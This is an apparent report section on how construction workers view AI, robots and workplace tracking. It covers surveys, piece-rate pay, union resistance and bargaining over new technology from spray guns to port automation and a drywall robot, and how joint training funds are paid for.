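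The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which publishes safety codes and sells access to an AI assistant, polled 512 US workers in late 2025. Construction Superintendent's *Skilled Workers Look to Technology Amid Workforce Shortages* reports that most expected AI use to grow considerably in 2026, but many thought better training should have priority. The sample included people in healthcare, education and government, so it is a poor guide to the views of site trades. The NFPA later surveyed 326 people at its own conference, and 87% said technology had made their jobs easier over five years (Facilities Management Advisor's *AI and Training Are Top of Mind for Skilled Trade Workers*). People who attend a trade conference are probably keener on new tools than those who stay on site.

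BambooHR, which sells personnel software, found in 2026 that more than 80% of construction workers thought their skills protected them from losing their jobs to AI. ForConstructionPros' *Construction Labor Shortages Remain a Concern Despite Limited AI Disruption* reports that 48% of construction leaders said autonomous and robotic technologies could meaningfully reduce the need for labour within a decade. Both groups could be right, because the workers were asked about AI and the leaders about robots.

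Rapid Global, a seller of workplace safety software, asked British managers and workers the same questions in August 2025. Of 146 managers, 51% said their business was ready to adopt AI to improve safety, but only 20% of 88 workers agreed (Construction Briefing's *Construction leaders ready to embrace automation. But are their workers?*). Managers were also more likely to expect new technology to cut risk, by 75% to 44%. With samples this small, each of these 31-point gaps could be off by about 12 points either way, even if the samples were random. The readiness question was about the firm, so workers who answered no may have been thinking of its old equipment and may not object to AI.

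### Work, hours and piece rates

Many building workers are paid by the amount of work they finish, so a robot can cut their pay without taking their job. Suppose a painter earns $2 a square metre and covers 100 square metres on an average day, making $200. A robot takes over the long walls, where he is fastest, and leaves him the corners, window surrounds and narrow rooms, where he covers only 60 square metres a day. At the old rate he makes $120, and the rate would have to rise to $3.33 to restore his pay. He also earns nothing while he waits for somebody to reset the machine. A painter on an hourly wage avoids both losses unless the contractor cuts his hours.

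In Zhang's study, 19 of the 40 workers said the company must guarantee their income however well the robot performed. Some would accept a robot that slowed them down if they had a reasonable income, for example from time-based pay. They were unwilling to earn less even if a robot saved them effort.

Thirty-five of the same 40 workers said their attitude depended on how much the robot helped them, since a robot that saves time lets a piece-rate worker earn more. Some said they would buy a really useful robot themselves. Overall, 17 were positive about robots, 12 neutral and 11 negative, so at least 12 of the 23 who saw robots as competitors were not negative about them.

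Workers aged 30 to 49 were the least favourable. The overall total implies that about five of these 19 were positive, compared with five of the seven workers in their twenties and half of those in their fifties. The interviews and site managers suggested that the middle group was under more financial pressure and that the oldest workers were close to retirement.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Dual-Edged Sword Effect of Human–Robot Collaboration on Migrant Workers’ Well-Being*, surveyed 382 rural migrants twice over two weeks in 12 Chinese factories, not on building sites. Migrants who reported working more closely with robots rated their pay, hours, prospects and recognition more highly, which went with greater well-being. They were also more anxious about robots replacing them, which went with lower well-being. The gain through better work was larger, at 0.110 units of well-being for each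 unit of collaboration, than the loss through anxiety, at 0.043.

The balance depended on whether workers felt that their employer supported them, for example by caring about their welfare.

| Support from employer | Through better work | Through replacement anxiety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.058 | −0.103 | −0.045 |
| High | +0.120 | −0.023 | +0.097 |

Among workers who reported high support from their employer, the anxiety effect was too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests a problem for construction, where a bricklayer may work for a subcontractor for only a few weeks and have little reason to expect support. But the study can't show that support causes the difference. Contented workers may rate both their employer and their lives highly, and personnel departments helped distribute the questionnaires, which may have discouraged complaints.

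### Cameras, trackers and wearables

How people feel about AI at work depends heavily on its purpose. In spring 2024, the EU's Eurobarometer survey asked 26,415 adults from the general public, not construction workers specifically, about eight workplace uses of AI. The share of positive answers ranged from 16% to 67%. *Beyond Positive Response Rates* (Roszkowska and Wachowicz, 2026) reanalysed the answers and found wide support for using AI to improve workers' safety, but little for using it to monitor workers or fire them automatically.

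The same device can protect construction workers and monitor them. A tag that warns a labourer when an excavator is reversing towards him has to track his location, and the same data shows how long he spent away from his work area. Location tracking doesn't need AI, but software that recognises people and activities makes it easy to search weeks of records or video for anyone standing still.

Construction workers have resisted location tracking because they feared that managers would discover idle time, according to *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors*. Even people who work hard have reason to fear this, because building work involves a lot of waiting, and a tracker can't distinguish a plasterer who is avoiding work from one who is waiting for the electrician to finish.

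More than half of the German craft workers interviewed for *Digitalisation in Craft Enterprises* mentioned stress from surveillance by employers and customers. Their firms used vehicle GPS, digital driver's logs and time records that included location, which employers could use to compare workers' speeds. One employee said app data could show how long he had taken for lunch. Managers thought the records helped workers justify their hours to customers who disputed the bill.

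Workers also worry about wearable sensors, because a device that monitors heat stress may reveal a heart condition that a roofer has kept from his employer. *Digital Innovations for Occupational Safety* lists undisclosed medical conditions among the obstacles to using wearables, along with fears that managers will use them to catch workers who are idle. Some devices are also poorly suited to heavy work in hot weather.

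Not all workers share these objections. Construction workers who tried small motion sensors in a study of muscle and joint injuries reported little physical or mental discomfort, and less than managers had expected (*Wearable Inertial Measurement Unit Sensing System for Musculoskeletal Disorders Prevention in Construction*). Workers seem to care more about control over their data than about the device. In *Lessons Learned on the Use of Wearables in Tracking Health Indicators*, 11 (41%) of the North Carolina farmworkers who were offered fitness trackers worried about GPS tracking. All 11 were reassured when the researchers explained that they would not collect location data. A review, *Wearable device-based interventions in heat-exposed outdoor workers*, reports that people use sensors for longer if they can decide whether to share the data.

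A contractor may find it harder to give the same reassurance. The researchers had no power over the farmworkers' jobs, but a contractor who promises to use location data only for safety could still use it to judge workers when a project runs late.

### Skill and status

Support for robots in Zhang's study varied by trade. All three electricians and four of the five handymen were positive, but only two of the ten painters and one of the six tilers were. Tilers said that they constantly adjust their work to the site and that robots lack the intelligence to do so. Zhang and colleagues suggest that electricians' specialised knowledge makes them more open to technology. A simpler explanation is that the robots being tested worked on walls and floors and did no wiring, so they were less of a threat to electricians' work.

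Attitudes followed a similar pattern by experience. Ten of the 16 workers with under ten years in the industry were positive, but only one of the six with more than 30 years was. A tiler with that much experience has spent decades learning to tile crooked walls. That skill earns him higher pay and his crew's respect, and a robot that makes it less necessary threatens both, even if he keeps his job.

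Psychologists describe part of this as an identity threat. According to *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior*, a study of the general workforce, people express who they are through the tasks they do, so the prospect of AI taking those tasks makes them insecure even before it happens. Construction workers may be especially sensitive because 77% of those BambooHR surveyed already felt their profession was undervalued.

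In the Volvo poll, 26% of workers also feared that their work would become less sociable, according to myosh's *Construction workers divided on safety of robots*.

Losing trade skills could also create practical problems. In *Construction must preserve trades knowledge to know when AI is wrong*, Mazzariello (2026), an executive and union carpenter, argues that people need trade knowledge to catch AI's mistakes. Mazzariello wants apprenticeships to include technology training so that the industry keeps its older knowledge while it adopts new tools. This is an opinion, but a plausible one. If a robot does the long, simple walls, apprentices lose the work they would normally practise on before attempting corners.

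### Safety and responsibility for mistakes

More people in the Volvo poll worried about safety than about job loss. Forty-six percent feared that automation and AI would make sites more dangerous, while about three in ten thought the technology would make them safer. Some also worried that they wouldn't know whom to blame if something went wrong.

Blame for a chatbot's mistake falls fairly clearly on the worker. If a model quotes an outdated electrical rule, the electrician who relied on it has to redo the work, and may have signed the certificate. Suppose a chatbot saves ten minutes on each code question, but one answer in 100 leads to 20 hours of rework. Over 100 questions, the electrician saves just under 17 hours and loses 20. If he spends five minutes checking each answer in the code book and catches the error, he still saves about eight hours. So an electrician who refuses to act on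 unchecked answers may have worked out that the rework would take more time than the chatbot saves.

Workers also have to fix robots' mistakes. Twenty-one of Zhang's 40 interviewees named the quality of the robot's work as an important factor for this reason. Most preferred to finish a job in one go and did not want to help a robot with rework.

Many firms have not settled who is responsible when AI is wrong. The law firm Jones Walker surveyed 125 US construction executives and found widespread AI use but gaps in written policies, contract protections and employee training (Contractor, *Construction AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Cybersecurity Controls*, 2026). A Berkeley Research Group survey found that construction lagged behind other industries on policies for human oversight of AI (Loria, *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs*, 2026). Without a policy, a foreman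 who follows a wrong answer from AI can't be sure that the firm will back him.

### Tools that fail on site

Some workers object to the machines because they have tried them. *Human-centered assessment of robotics and exoskeletons in construction industry* (Niehaus, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) reports four small trials with 37 participants, most of them at an outdoor site in Spain. The robots were prototypes, while the exoskeleton, a frame that supports the shoulders, was a finished product.

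| Technology | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled arm that fills floor joints | 10 | Most rated its usability good or excellent |
| Robot that hands bricks to a bricklayer | 8 | Average usability of 59.7 out of 100 |
| Similar robot steered by hand gestures | 10 | Usability scores of 27.5 to 42.5 |
| Exoskeleton for bricklaying at shoulder height | 9 | All but one preferred working with it |

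Participants in the gesture trial, held in a Norwegian laboratory, rated the idea highly beforehand, but their ratings fell by about one point on a five-point scale after they used it. Bricklayers mainly complained that they lacked control over the brick-handing robot, which they could not start or stop themselves. They also found it hard to tell what the robot was doing, partly because they could barely see its display in bright light.

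Everyday users have similar complaints about control. An EU survey included 2,313 construction workers, and 2.5% of them, or about 58 people, used interactive robots. Among these users, 78% said the robots set the pace of their work and 28% said the robots reduced their autonomy, though the percentages are rough because the group is small. Just over a quarter said robots increased their workload, a smaller share than for any other device in the survey.

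Workers on the Chinese project named common obstacles to robots on building sites, such as uneven floors and blocked routes, and 19 of the 40 said that a robot's adaptability affected whether they would accept it. Most of the neutral workers said they would accept robots once the technology was mature, so better machines might persuade them, though such machines would also be closer to replacing them. Workers did not mind that robots couldn't reach corners and narrow spaces, because this left work for people.

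### Language and digital skills

Language could be a serious barrier in an industry where one in three US trades workers is an immigrant. A safety alert in English is little help to a drywall crew that works in Spanish, and a worker who can't read the instructions may be blamed for misusing a machine. A generative AI chatbot could help by translating a method statement or answering a spoken question in the worker's own language. But translation can introduce errors, and the workers least able to read the original are the least likely to notice them.

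There is little direct evidence on how often language leads construction workers to reject AI. Niehaus and colleagues expected communication problems in Spain, so they translated their questionnaires and kept the wording simple, but they did not test whether language caused any rejection.

Digital skills have attracted more attention, mostly in surveys of office professionals. Sawhney and Pitman report that 46% of more than 2,200 construction professionals put a lack of skilled staff among their organisation's top three barriers to adopting AI. Skilled staff here includes people who can set up and connect the software, so the figure does not show how many firms have tradespeople without basic digital skills. Most tradespeople already carry a phone. A bigger difficulty may be judging whether an AI answer is right, which takes trade knowledge as well as digital skill.

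### Whether low use is resistance

Only 20% of respondents in the RICS survey counted resistance to change among the top three barriers to AI, fewer than chose skills, integration with existing systems (37%), data quality (30%) or cost (29%). As professionals describing their organisations, they may have underestimated resistance on site, but they had little reason to play it down. Researchers and contractors still sometimes treat low use of a technology as a sign that workers oppose it. Park, Yu and colleagues, who studied robots in US construction, note that the industry often blames low use on resistance from workers who fear losing their jobs or having to learn new methods.

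Lack of access explains nearly all of the low use of robots. Only 3% of European construction enterprises report having robotic systems, compared with 9% in manufacturing, and workers can't refuse a machine their employer doesn't own. Site managers in Zhang's study said companies usually made workers use robots without consulting them, and most workers would go along with it. Workers' compliance shows little about what they think of the robots.

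Chatbots are easier to access because anyone with a phone can use one, and some employees do so without permission. *Contractors worry about 'shadow AI' use by employees* (Thibault, 2026) describes contractors' fears that staff are putting company information into unapproved tools. This is the opposite of resistance, and official figures may understate use as a result. However, the information at risk includes bids and schedules, so many of these employees probably work in offices.

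Designing Buildings' *Builders embrace AI as pressures mount across construction* (2026) reports a survey of British builders covering the first half of 2026, in which 57% of businesses used AI more than they had a year earlier and 22% did not use it at all. A small firm may count as a user because its owner writes quotations with a chatbot, even if nobody on site uses it.

Many tradespeople may have little use for the tools because most of their work is manual. DEWALT's respondents named training as the main barrier, but training would not give an apprentice who pulls cable all day more questions to ask a chatbot.

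Lack of access, training and need therefore explain low use better than resistance does, although the evidence is weaker for chatbots than for robots. Pollsters could separate these explanations by asking workers whether they have an AI tool for their job, whether their work gives them a reason to use it and, if both are true, why they don't use it.

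## How workers resist or bargain over new technology

Workers can resist a tool on their own, by leaving it in the van, or through a union that can stop the whole job. The table lists the main forms of resistance from least to most organised, with the technologies for which there is reasonable evidence of each.

| Form of resistance | Documented for |
|---|---|
| Not using a tool | Unclear for AI, because low use has other causes |
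| Working around it | Little direct evidence in construction |
| Refusing to be recorded | Location trackers on building sites |
| Work rules | Paint sprayers, hoists |
| Strikes | Paint rollers, automated port equipment |
| Contract clauses | Precut doors, port cranes, a drywall robot |
| Lobbying over codes and licences | Drywall, paint sprayers, driverless lorries |

Most of the evidence on how workers resist or bargain over new technology concerns technology that came before AI. In the best-documented response to an AI-controlled robot on building sites, the drywall finishers' union in northern California negotiated over the robot instead of blocking it.

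### Resistance without a union

An electrician can ignore a chatbot without anyone noticing, because the customer sees only the wiring. Robots are harder to ignore, but a crew can delay one by clearing its corridor slowly. Workers can also appear to use a system as intended while working around it, for example by filling in a week's digital safety forms on Friday afternoon or leaving a location tag in the site cabin. Nobody knows how common these workarounds are, partly because they work only while managers don't notice them.

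In Britain, workers' resistance to location tracking, described earlier, follows a history of secret record-keeping. In 2009 the UK's data protection regulator raided the Consulting Association, which kept secret files on 3,213 construction workers for building firms to check before hiring. Some files recorded union activity or complaints about safety. Workers who know this history may reasonably wonder who will see the data from a smart helmet.

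Under German law, if staff have elected a works council to represent them, their employer needs the council's agreement before introducing equipment that can monitor their behaviour or performance. Staff can elect a council only in workplaces with at least five permanent employees, and many small craft firms have no council.

### Limits on sprayers, rollers and output

Painters' unions spent decades trying to limit faster painting methods. The spray gun arrived in the early 1900s, when paint often contained lead, and increased painters' exposure to lead. Between the First World War and 1931, the US union fought employers and paint manufacturers for legal restrictions on spray guns. It made some gains in the 1920s but ultimately failed.

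The union also tried to discipline its own members. *Union Over-Ruled*, a wartime newspaper report, describes a Miami judge's order that stopped the union from punishing painters for hurrying defence jobs, in a dispute over using sprayers instead of brushes. In *United States v. Bay Area Painters and Dec. Joint Com* (1943), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered an agreement to limit sprayers on local contracts and thought it would probably reduce sales of the equipment. Limiting a tool can therefore hurt its maker even if the union has no quarrel with that company, a problem that came up again over precut doors.

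In the 1950s, members of a local painters' union struck for a contract clause banning paint rollers on union jobs. The union argued that rollers harmed painters' health and gave a poorer finish than brushes. Contractors complained to a court, which found that rollers did not harm health.

New York's painters limited output directly through their union, District Council 9, which set a quota of 11.5 rooms a week for each painter, or about three hours a room in a 35-hour week. A painter who could finish 16 rooms with a roller would still paint only 11.5, so the contractor would pay the same wages per room and need as many painters as before.

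The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces US law on unions. Its *Brotherhood of Painters, District No. 9* records that contractors and the union discussed the quota in contract talks but could not agree on it. The union lost in a federal appeals court in 1971. A dissenting judge, quoted by the legal research service Alexi, said the majority had in effect treated the quota as a breach of the contract's clause on working hours. Forty years later the same union conceded some work rules and accepted a one-year wage freeze, ENR (2011) reported.

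*Building Trade Unions*, an older guide to unions' attitudes to prefabrication, describes research by Haber and Levinson that found three union strategies for dealing with new methods: obstruction, competition and control. Painters obstructed the spray gun, though they rarely banned it outright. Bricklayers competed with brick substitutes by approving a larger brick. Carpenters sought control of small power tools, accepting them as long as union members operated them. The guide suggests that a local union with many unemployed members may obstruct or compete, while one with plenty of work may welcome a tool that raises output.

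Unions can also use work rules to bargain. A New York roofers' rule published by NYC Building Trades restricts hoisting machines on structures under 35 feet high. Contractors must ask union officials for an exception, which the officials can grant where other ways of lifting are impractical.

Such rules may have had less effect than their wording suggests. In *Wages and Work Practices in Union and Open Shop Construction*, Bourdon (1982) interviewed union and non-union contractors in two US metropolitan areas and found that both groups used virtually the same technology. He found little consistent or successful resistance to labour-saving materials and tools, and firms often modified or ignored union rules on small jobs. The finding is more credible because his interviewees were employers, who had reason to complain about resistance. They did complain that the rules of ironworkers and operating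 engineers required unnecessary labour.

### Precut doors and the Supreme Court

In the 1960s a contractor called Frouge was building a housing project in Philadelphia that needed 3,600 doors. Carpenters on such projects normally cut blank doors to fit on site, including the recesses for hinges and knobs, but Frouge ordered doors that a factory had already cut. Its agreement with the carpenters' union said that members would not handle such doors, so the union told its carpenters not to hang them, and Frouge switched to blank ones.

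The door manufacturers argued that this was an illegal boycott. US law bans secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures a neutral employer in order to affect a different one. In *National Woodwork Manufacturers Association v. NLRB* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the union. The test was whether the clause concerned the contractor's relations with its own employees, and the Court found that it did, because the carpenters were preserving work they had traditionally done. The union had refused even precut doors made by its own members, so it was not singling out non-union factories.

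Small changes in the facts can reverse the result. The NLRB ruled on two related disputes that the union did not take to the Supreme Court.

| What the union refused | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Precut doors chosen by the contractor | Lawful | The clause preserved the carpenters' own work |
| Precut doors required by the owner's contract | Unlawful | The contractor did not control the choice |
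| Woodwork without a union label | Unlawful | The clause was aimed at other firms' labour relations |

In 1977, the Supreme Court accepted the reasoning about control in a case about pipefitters who refused to install heating and cooling units with factory-fitted pipes.

By the same logic, a US union could probably insist that its members finish the drywall when a contractor decides to bring in a robot, but it could not refuse one company's robots in order to punish that company. Factory-made bathrooms are harder to resist, because if the building's owner specifies them, the plumbing contractor cannot give the work back to its plumbers.

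An exception in the law also lets construction unions and employers restrict subcontracting of work done on site, for example by requiring union subcontractors, but it does not cover factory work. US unions therefore have more legal power over robots used on site than over prefabrication, which removed 90% of the site trades' hours in the earlier bathroom example.

### What dockworkers got for accepting machines

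Dockworkers have gone further than building workers in negotiating what they get in return for accepting machines. ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* (1960) contains the text of a deal between the West Coast dockworkers' union, the ILWU, and port employers. The deal let employers use labour-saving machines, change working methods and stop hiring men they did not need. The minimum gang in a ship's hold fell from the customary eight men to four.

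In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund, on top of $1.5 million already collected. The annual payment was about 5% of what they spent on longshore labour in 1960. The fund paid for early retirement, death benefits and guaranteed minimum weekly pay. The guarantee covered only fully registered men already working on the docks, and only for hours lost to new methods, not to a fall in trade. If the union broke the agreement by striking, employers could cut their contributions by up to $13,650 a day.

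The guarantee never paid out, because average hours did not fall below the 35-hour minimum. Figures from *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) help explain why. By 1966 dockworkers handled 40% more cargo per hour, but total cargo had grown by more than half, so total hours rose by 12%. The union shared out the unspent guarantee money, which came to $1,223 each for 8,726 men. One estimate put the employers' net gain at $120 million, about four times what they had paid in.

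The next contract, in 1966, offered $13,000 to men who retired at 62 with 25 years' service, but it dropped the pay guarantee. Shipping companies then moved more cargo into containers, and by 1977 hours had fallen 55% from their 1966 level. The union struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972, partly over who would handle containers. It won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week, paid for by a charge of $1 a ton on containerised cargo.

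Containers eliminated thousands of union jobs while pay rose dramatically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck*. The dockworkers' 1960 deal thus protected existing workers much better than those who might have joined later. A similar deal in construction could protect qualified workers while firms took on fewer apprentices.

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), a separate union on the East and Gulf coasts, kept more control over new machines. Its members struck for three days in October 2024 and approved a six-year contract in February 2025, with nearly 99% in favour, according to Fortune (2025). Top hourly pay will rise from $39 to $63.

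The *Master Contract* published by USMX, the port employers' alliance, bans terminals and container-handling equipment that work without human interaction. It also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. Employers may add semi-automated container-stacking cranes, but each new one must have at least one operator while the terminal is handling ships and lorries at the same time.

Before buying technology that changes staffing, an employer must notify the union and negotiate. Local talks can last 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days to resolve any remaining issues. If it fails, the dispute goes to an arbitrator after up to 30 more days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days after the arbitration ends. The whole process can take seven months plus the hearing. A terminal that introduces technology in breach of these rules pays $10,000 a day.

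The ban on full automation still allows a lot of partial automation. Before the deal, the union's executive vice-president, Dennis Daggett, had said that semi-automated cranes did 95% of their work without human help (Recycling Today (2025)). These cranes need less labour than conventional ones, even with the extra staff the union won (Labor Notes, *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*). The contract runs until September 2030, and it is too recent to show how many jobs it has saved. Melissa Atkins, an employment lawyer, told Supply Chain Dive (2025) that she expected disputes over technology to continue in future negotiations.

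Building unions would find these terms hard to copy. A terminal uses its cranes in one place for many years, so its owner can wait seven months for permission, whereas a drywall job may last a few weeks. The union and contractors would have to agree on robot staffing for a whole region before anyone bid for the work.

The savings may also be too small to compensate workers fully. In the earlier bricklaying example, the robot reduced bricklayers' and labourers' pay by about $30,000 on a job of 40,000 bricks, but the contractor saved only $12,000 because much of the saving on wages went on renting and moving the machine. Giving workers all $12,000 would replace only 40% of their lost pay. The contractor could afford a pay guarantee only if the crew found other work for most of the lost days, as West Coast dockworkers did while trade was growing.

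### Robots and AI in building agreements

Building unions that have dealt with robots have mostly followed the carpenters' old strategy of accepting a machine if their members operate it. Canvas, which makes the drywall-finishing robot described earlier, approached the painters' and finishers' union before it had customers, according to ENR. It signed a contract with the union's District Council 16 and hires union members to run the machines (Construction Equipment Guide). Robert Williams III, the council's business manager, told Construction Dive that the robot created "meaningful union career opportunities".

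Many members were less confident. Two finishers who had used the machine told Walls & Ceilings that nearly everyone in their trade expected it to take their jobs. Both had come to like it, especially because it did the sanding.

Deciding who operates a machine does not determine how many operators the job needs or what they earn. According to Bluebeam, a construction software company, Canvas says that a crew can produce good work with its robot after four months, while learning to trowel by hand takes four years. If so, contractors will have more people to choose from, and finishers will depend more on the union's contract to keep their pay up.

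The International Union of Operating Engineers, whose members drive cranes and excavators, formed a training partnership with Built Robotics, a maker of self-driving controls for earthmoving machines. If one member later supervises three excavators, the union would keep the work, but two operators would have to find other jobs.

Unions also compete with one another for new work. NYC Building Trades' *Painting* lists rulings that gave a sprayed waterproof coating to the roofers and a sprayed ceiling material to the painters. The AFL-CIO Building and Construction Trades Department's *Plan for the Settlement of Jurisdictional Disputes in the Construction Industry* (2011) sets out a procedure for settling disputes over which union does the work in the US and Canada. A robot that drills ceiling holes for pipes, cables and ducts could easily start such a dispute, since plumbers, electricians and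 sheet-metal workers would each have a claim to operate it.

There is little public evidence that building unions won AI-specific contract clauses in 2025 or 2026. Existing clauses may provide some of the same protection. If a contract gives painters all surface finishing, the employer has to use them whether they work with a brush or operate a robot. But such a clause does not cover software that plans a crew's day or compares workers' speeds. For that, a union would need terms on notice, staffing and the use of data.

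Informal cooperation is a weaker substitute for formal bargaining. Under a partnership announced in December 2023, Microsoft agreed to take feedback on AI from members of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation. Ben Armstrong of MIT told SHRM, a human resources association, that workers might suggest ways to do a task better while developers tried to automate it completely.

In Britain, the union Unite, which represents workers in construction and many other industries, has drafted a model agreement under which employers would negotiate before introducing new technology. It has no force until an employer signs it, and over a third of people in UK construction are self-employed, so they have no employer to sign it.

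### Building codes, licences and data centres

Unions can also ask lawmakers and regulators to restrict a technology, and those restrictions affect non-union firms too. According to *Building Trade Unions*, American plasterers tried to keep drywall out of buildings through building codes and publicity campaigns, but they accepted the plaster gun, which made their own work faster. Drywall still became the normal way to finish American walls.

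Licensing laws already protect some trades. Where the law requires a licensed electrician to do or approve the wiring, a contractor cannot replace that person with a chatbot. Outside construction, the Teamsters, the US lorry drivers' union, backed Californian bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human operator in heavy driverless lorries. The legislature passed both, but the governor vetoed them. The bills would have affected deliveries to building sites as well as long-distance freight.

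Building unions have less reason to campaign against AI in general, because AI data centres employ their members. In April 2026 Microsoft and NABTU, the building unions' federation, extended their cooperation on training. Sean McGarvey, NABTU's president, told Axios that respected local workers could help persuade communities to accept data centres (Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom*). He also rejected the idea that the jobs are temporary, saying that scores or even hundreds of people would maintain and upgrade each site. That is far fewer than the 1,500 who may work there at the peak of construction.

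Unions' interest in data-centre construction makes them unlikely to side with residents who want to stop the projects, though that interest does not commit them to accepting robots on the sites. The shortage of electricians gives unions unusual power to demand terms on new technology, but members with plenty of overtime may see little need to use that power.

### Where workers have less bargaining power

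Most tradespeople in the US have no union contract that could limit the use of robots. The law generally protects non-union employees who act together over working conditions, for example by jointly objecting to a dangerous machine. But a contractor who hires by the project can choose not to call them back for the next job, and the reason would be hard to prove.

Self-employed workers lack even that protection, and in the US they may break competition law if they jointly set terms for their work. A self-employed plasterer can refuse to buy a spraying machine but cannot stop a competitor from buying one and quoting less.

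Immigrants without legal status have another reason to keep quiet. US labour law covers them, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that an employer who illegally fires them for union activity does not owe them back pay. A worker whose visa depends on a single employer also risks more by refusing to use a new machine. Workers who don't understand the language used in a site meeting have little chance to object there.

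Non-union competition limits what unions can demand. Bourdon found that many non-union firms used lower-paid, semi-skilled helpers to assemble prefabricated parts. If a union requires four workers on a machine that a non-union firm runs with two, the extra pair, at $50 an hour each, adds $10,000 to a 100-hour job, and the union contractor may lose the bid. Unions are in a stronger position on large, complex projects such as data centres than on small ones such as house extensions. Bourdon found that contractors on large, complex projects value unions' ability to supply many skilled workers quickly.

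### The employers' case against delay

Employers argue that slowing new technology leads to job losses by making firms less competitive. According to Fortune, port operators said US terminals had fallen behind those in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. Air Freight News (2023) argues that West Coast ports prospered in the 1960s because their union accepted mechanisation while the East Coast union resisted it. But growing trade with Asia would have favoured Pacific ports anyway, and West Coast dockworkers later lost thousands of jobs despite the extra cargo.

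The argument is stronger for a single firm than for a whole trade. If a bricklaying contractor cannot use a cheaper method, it may lose a job to a rival, and its crew then loses all its hours on that job instead of some of them. Lower prices bring much less extra work to the trade as a whole, as explained earlier.

Delay can also keep people doing dangerous work. Canvas, which makes a drywall-finishing robot, says that as many as one in four drywall workers suffer muscle and joint disorders. On one project with 17-foot ceilings, the robot spared workers from finishing the ceilings by hand and captured 99.9% of the sanding dust, Construction Dive reported. These figures come from Canvas, but sanding overhead is hard on the body, and a union that blocked the robot for a year would leave its members doing that work for another year.

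Faster machines can make work more dangerous, as spray equipment did for painters using lead paint. Even a safe machine can lead to injuries if the employer uses it to make people work too fast. The 1960 dock agreement addressed this by allowing labour-saving devices but prohibiting "speed-up", which it defined as an onerous workload on the individual worker.

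## How training schemes for construction workers are designed and paid for

A union that wins the right to operate a drywall robot needs somewhere to teach its members to use it. This training is hard to fund in construction because workers move between employers, so a firm that pays for a course may lose the worker a month later. US unions and employers share the cost through joint funds, British law requires larger building firms to pay a training levy, and Singapore's government pays for much of the training.

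| | US joint fund | British levy | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the content | Unions and employers, within federal standards | The industry training board, with employers and government | Government agencies |
| Who pays | Employers, per hour worked | Larger employers, as a share of what they pay workers | Government and employers |
| Who can benefit | Apprentices whom a local committee selects, and qualified members | Workers whose firm is registered | Citizens directly, migrants through their employer |
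| Pay while learning | Apprentice wages | Apprentice wages | An allowance for some older citizens |
| Proof of skill | Registered apprenticeship certificate | Vocational qualification | Trade test or course certificate |
| Job afterwards | Apprentices already have one, until the project ends | Apprentices already have one | No guarantee |

### The joint training fund

Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, US employers may not give money to a union. Training funds rely on an exception, which Beebe's *Trustee Handbook* (2017) describes for the people who run them. A written agreement must set out the payments, and an auditor must check the accounts every year. Employers and workers must have equal representation in running the fund, with a procedure for breaking ties. The money is held in a trust, so a union cannot spend it on a strike.

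Each local programme usually has a joint apprenticeship and training committee, with members from employers and unions, and often a coordinator to run it day to day. Federal standards recommend at least 144 hours of instruction a year alongside supervised work, and require a pay scale that rises as the apprentice learns. The Department of Labor or a state agency registers the programme, reviews its completion rate and can cancel its registration. Experienced tradespeople can teach if they also take training in teaching.

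Unions and employers have equal votes on a training fund's committee, which affects what the fund teaches about new technology. The contractors on the committee know which machines they may buy, so a course on operating those machines suits both sides. Employers would probably block a course on how to bargain over robots, and a union would have to pay for it from its own dues.

According to NABTU (2026), its unions and their contractors spend over $2.5 billion a year on more than 1,900 training centres in the US and Canada. More than 300,000 people were in registered apprenticeships in spring 2026, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast. Dividing this spending by the number of apprentices gives about $8,300 a year each, which overstates the cost of an apprentice because the money also pays for courses for qualified workers.

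### What one worker's hours pay for

One contract clause in Law Insider's *JATTF Contribution Sample Clauses* sets the employer's contribution at 75 cents per hour worked. The State of Colorado's *Colorado Apprenticeship 2025 Contribution Rates* (2025) shows that rates vary a lot between trades and places. The last column is for a worker who spends about three months of the year between projects.

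| Colorado union workers | Per hour | 2,000 hours | 1,500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofers | $0.16 | $320 | $240 |
| Electricians, residential (Denver) | $0.17 | $340 | $255 |
| Painters and drywall finishers | $0.30 | $600 | $450 |
| Carpenters (Local 555) | $0.55 | $1,100 | $825 |
| Electricians, commercial (Denver) | $0.68 | $1,360 | $1,020 |
| Plumbers (Denver) | $0.95 | $1,900 | $1,425 |
| Ironworkers, industrial (Local 24) | $1.84 | $3,680 | $2,760 |

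A Denver electrician on commercial work brings in $1,360 for training in a full year. If training an apprentice costs $8,300, it takes about six such electricians to support one. It would take 26 roofers to cover the same amount, although roofing is presumably cheaper to teach.

The drywall finishers' low contribution rate is a problem if robots spread, because their work is easier to mechanise than electricians' work. Their training fund collects less than half as much per hour as the electricians' fund. If 500 finishers work full time, it receives $300,000 a year, which has to cover apprentices' ordinary classes before it can pay for renting robots to practise on.

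Contributions also fall when members work fewer hours. If members lose a quarter of their hours, a training fund loses a quarter of its income, just when they have more time for courses. Reserves can cover the gap for a while.

Employers pay for the training, but workers probably bear part of the cost. Because unions and contractors bargain over the total cost of an hour's labour, ten cents more for training often means ten cents less for something else. Union members therefore have a reason to care whether the courses are good.

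### Who the funds leave out

About nine in ten US construction workers don't belong to a union, and few of their employers pay into a joint training fund for the hours they work. These firms train so little because competitors can hire away the workers they train, not only because of the cost. A non-union firm with nine electricians could raise $8,300 for an apprentice by setting aside 46 cents for each hour they work. But once the apprentice qualifies, a competitor that spent nothing on training can offer a dollar an hour more and hire him. With a joint fund, the competitor has also been paying for training, if it has signed the same union agreement.

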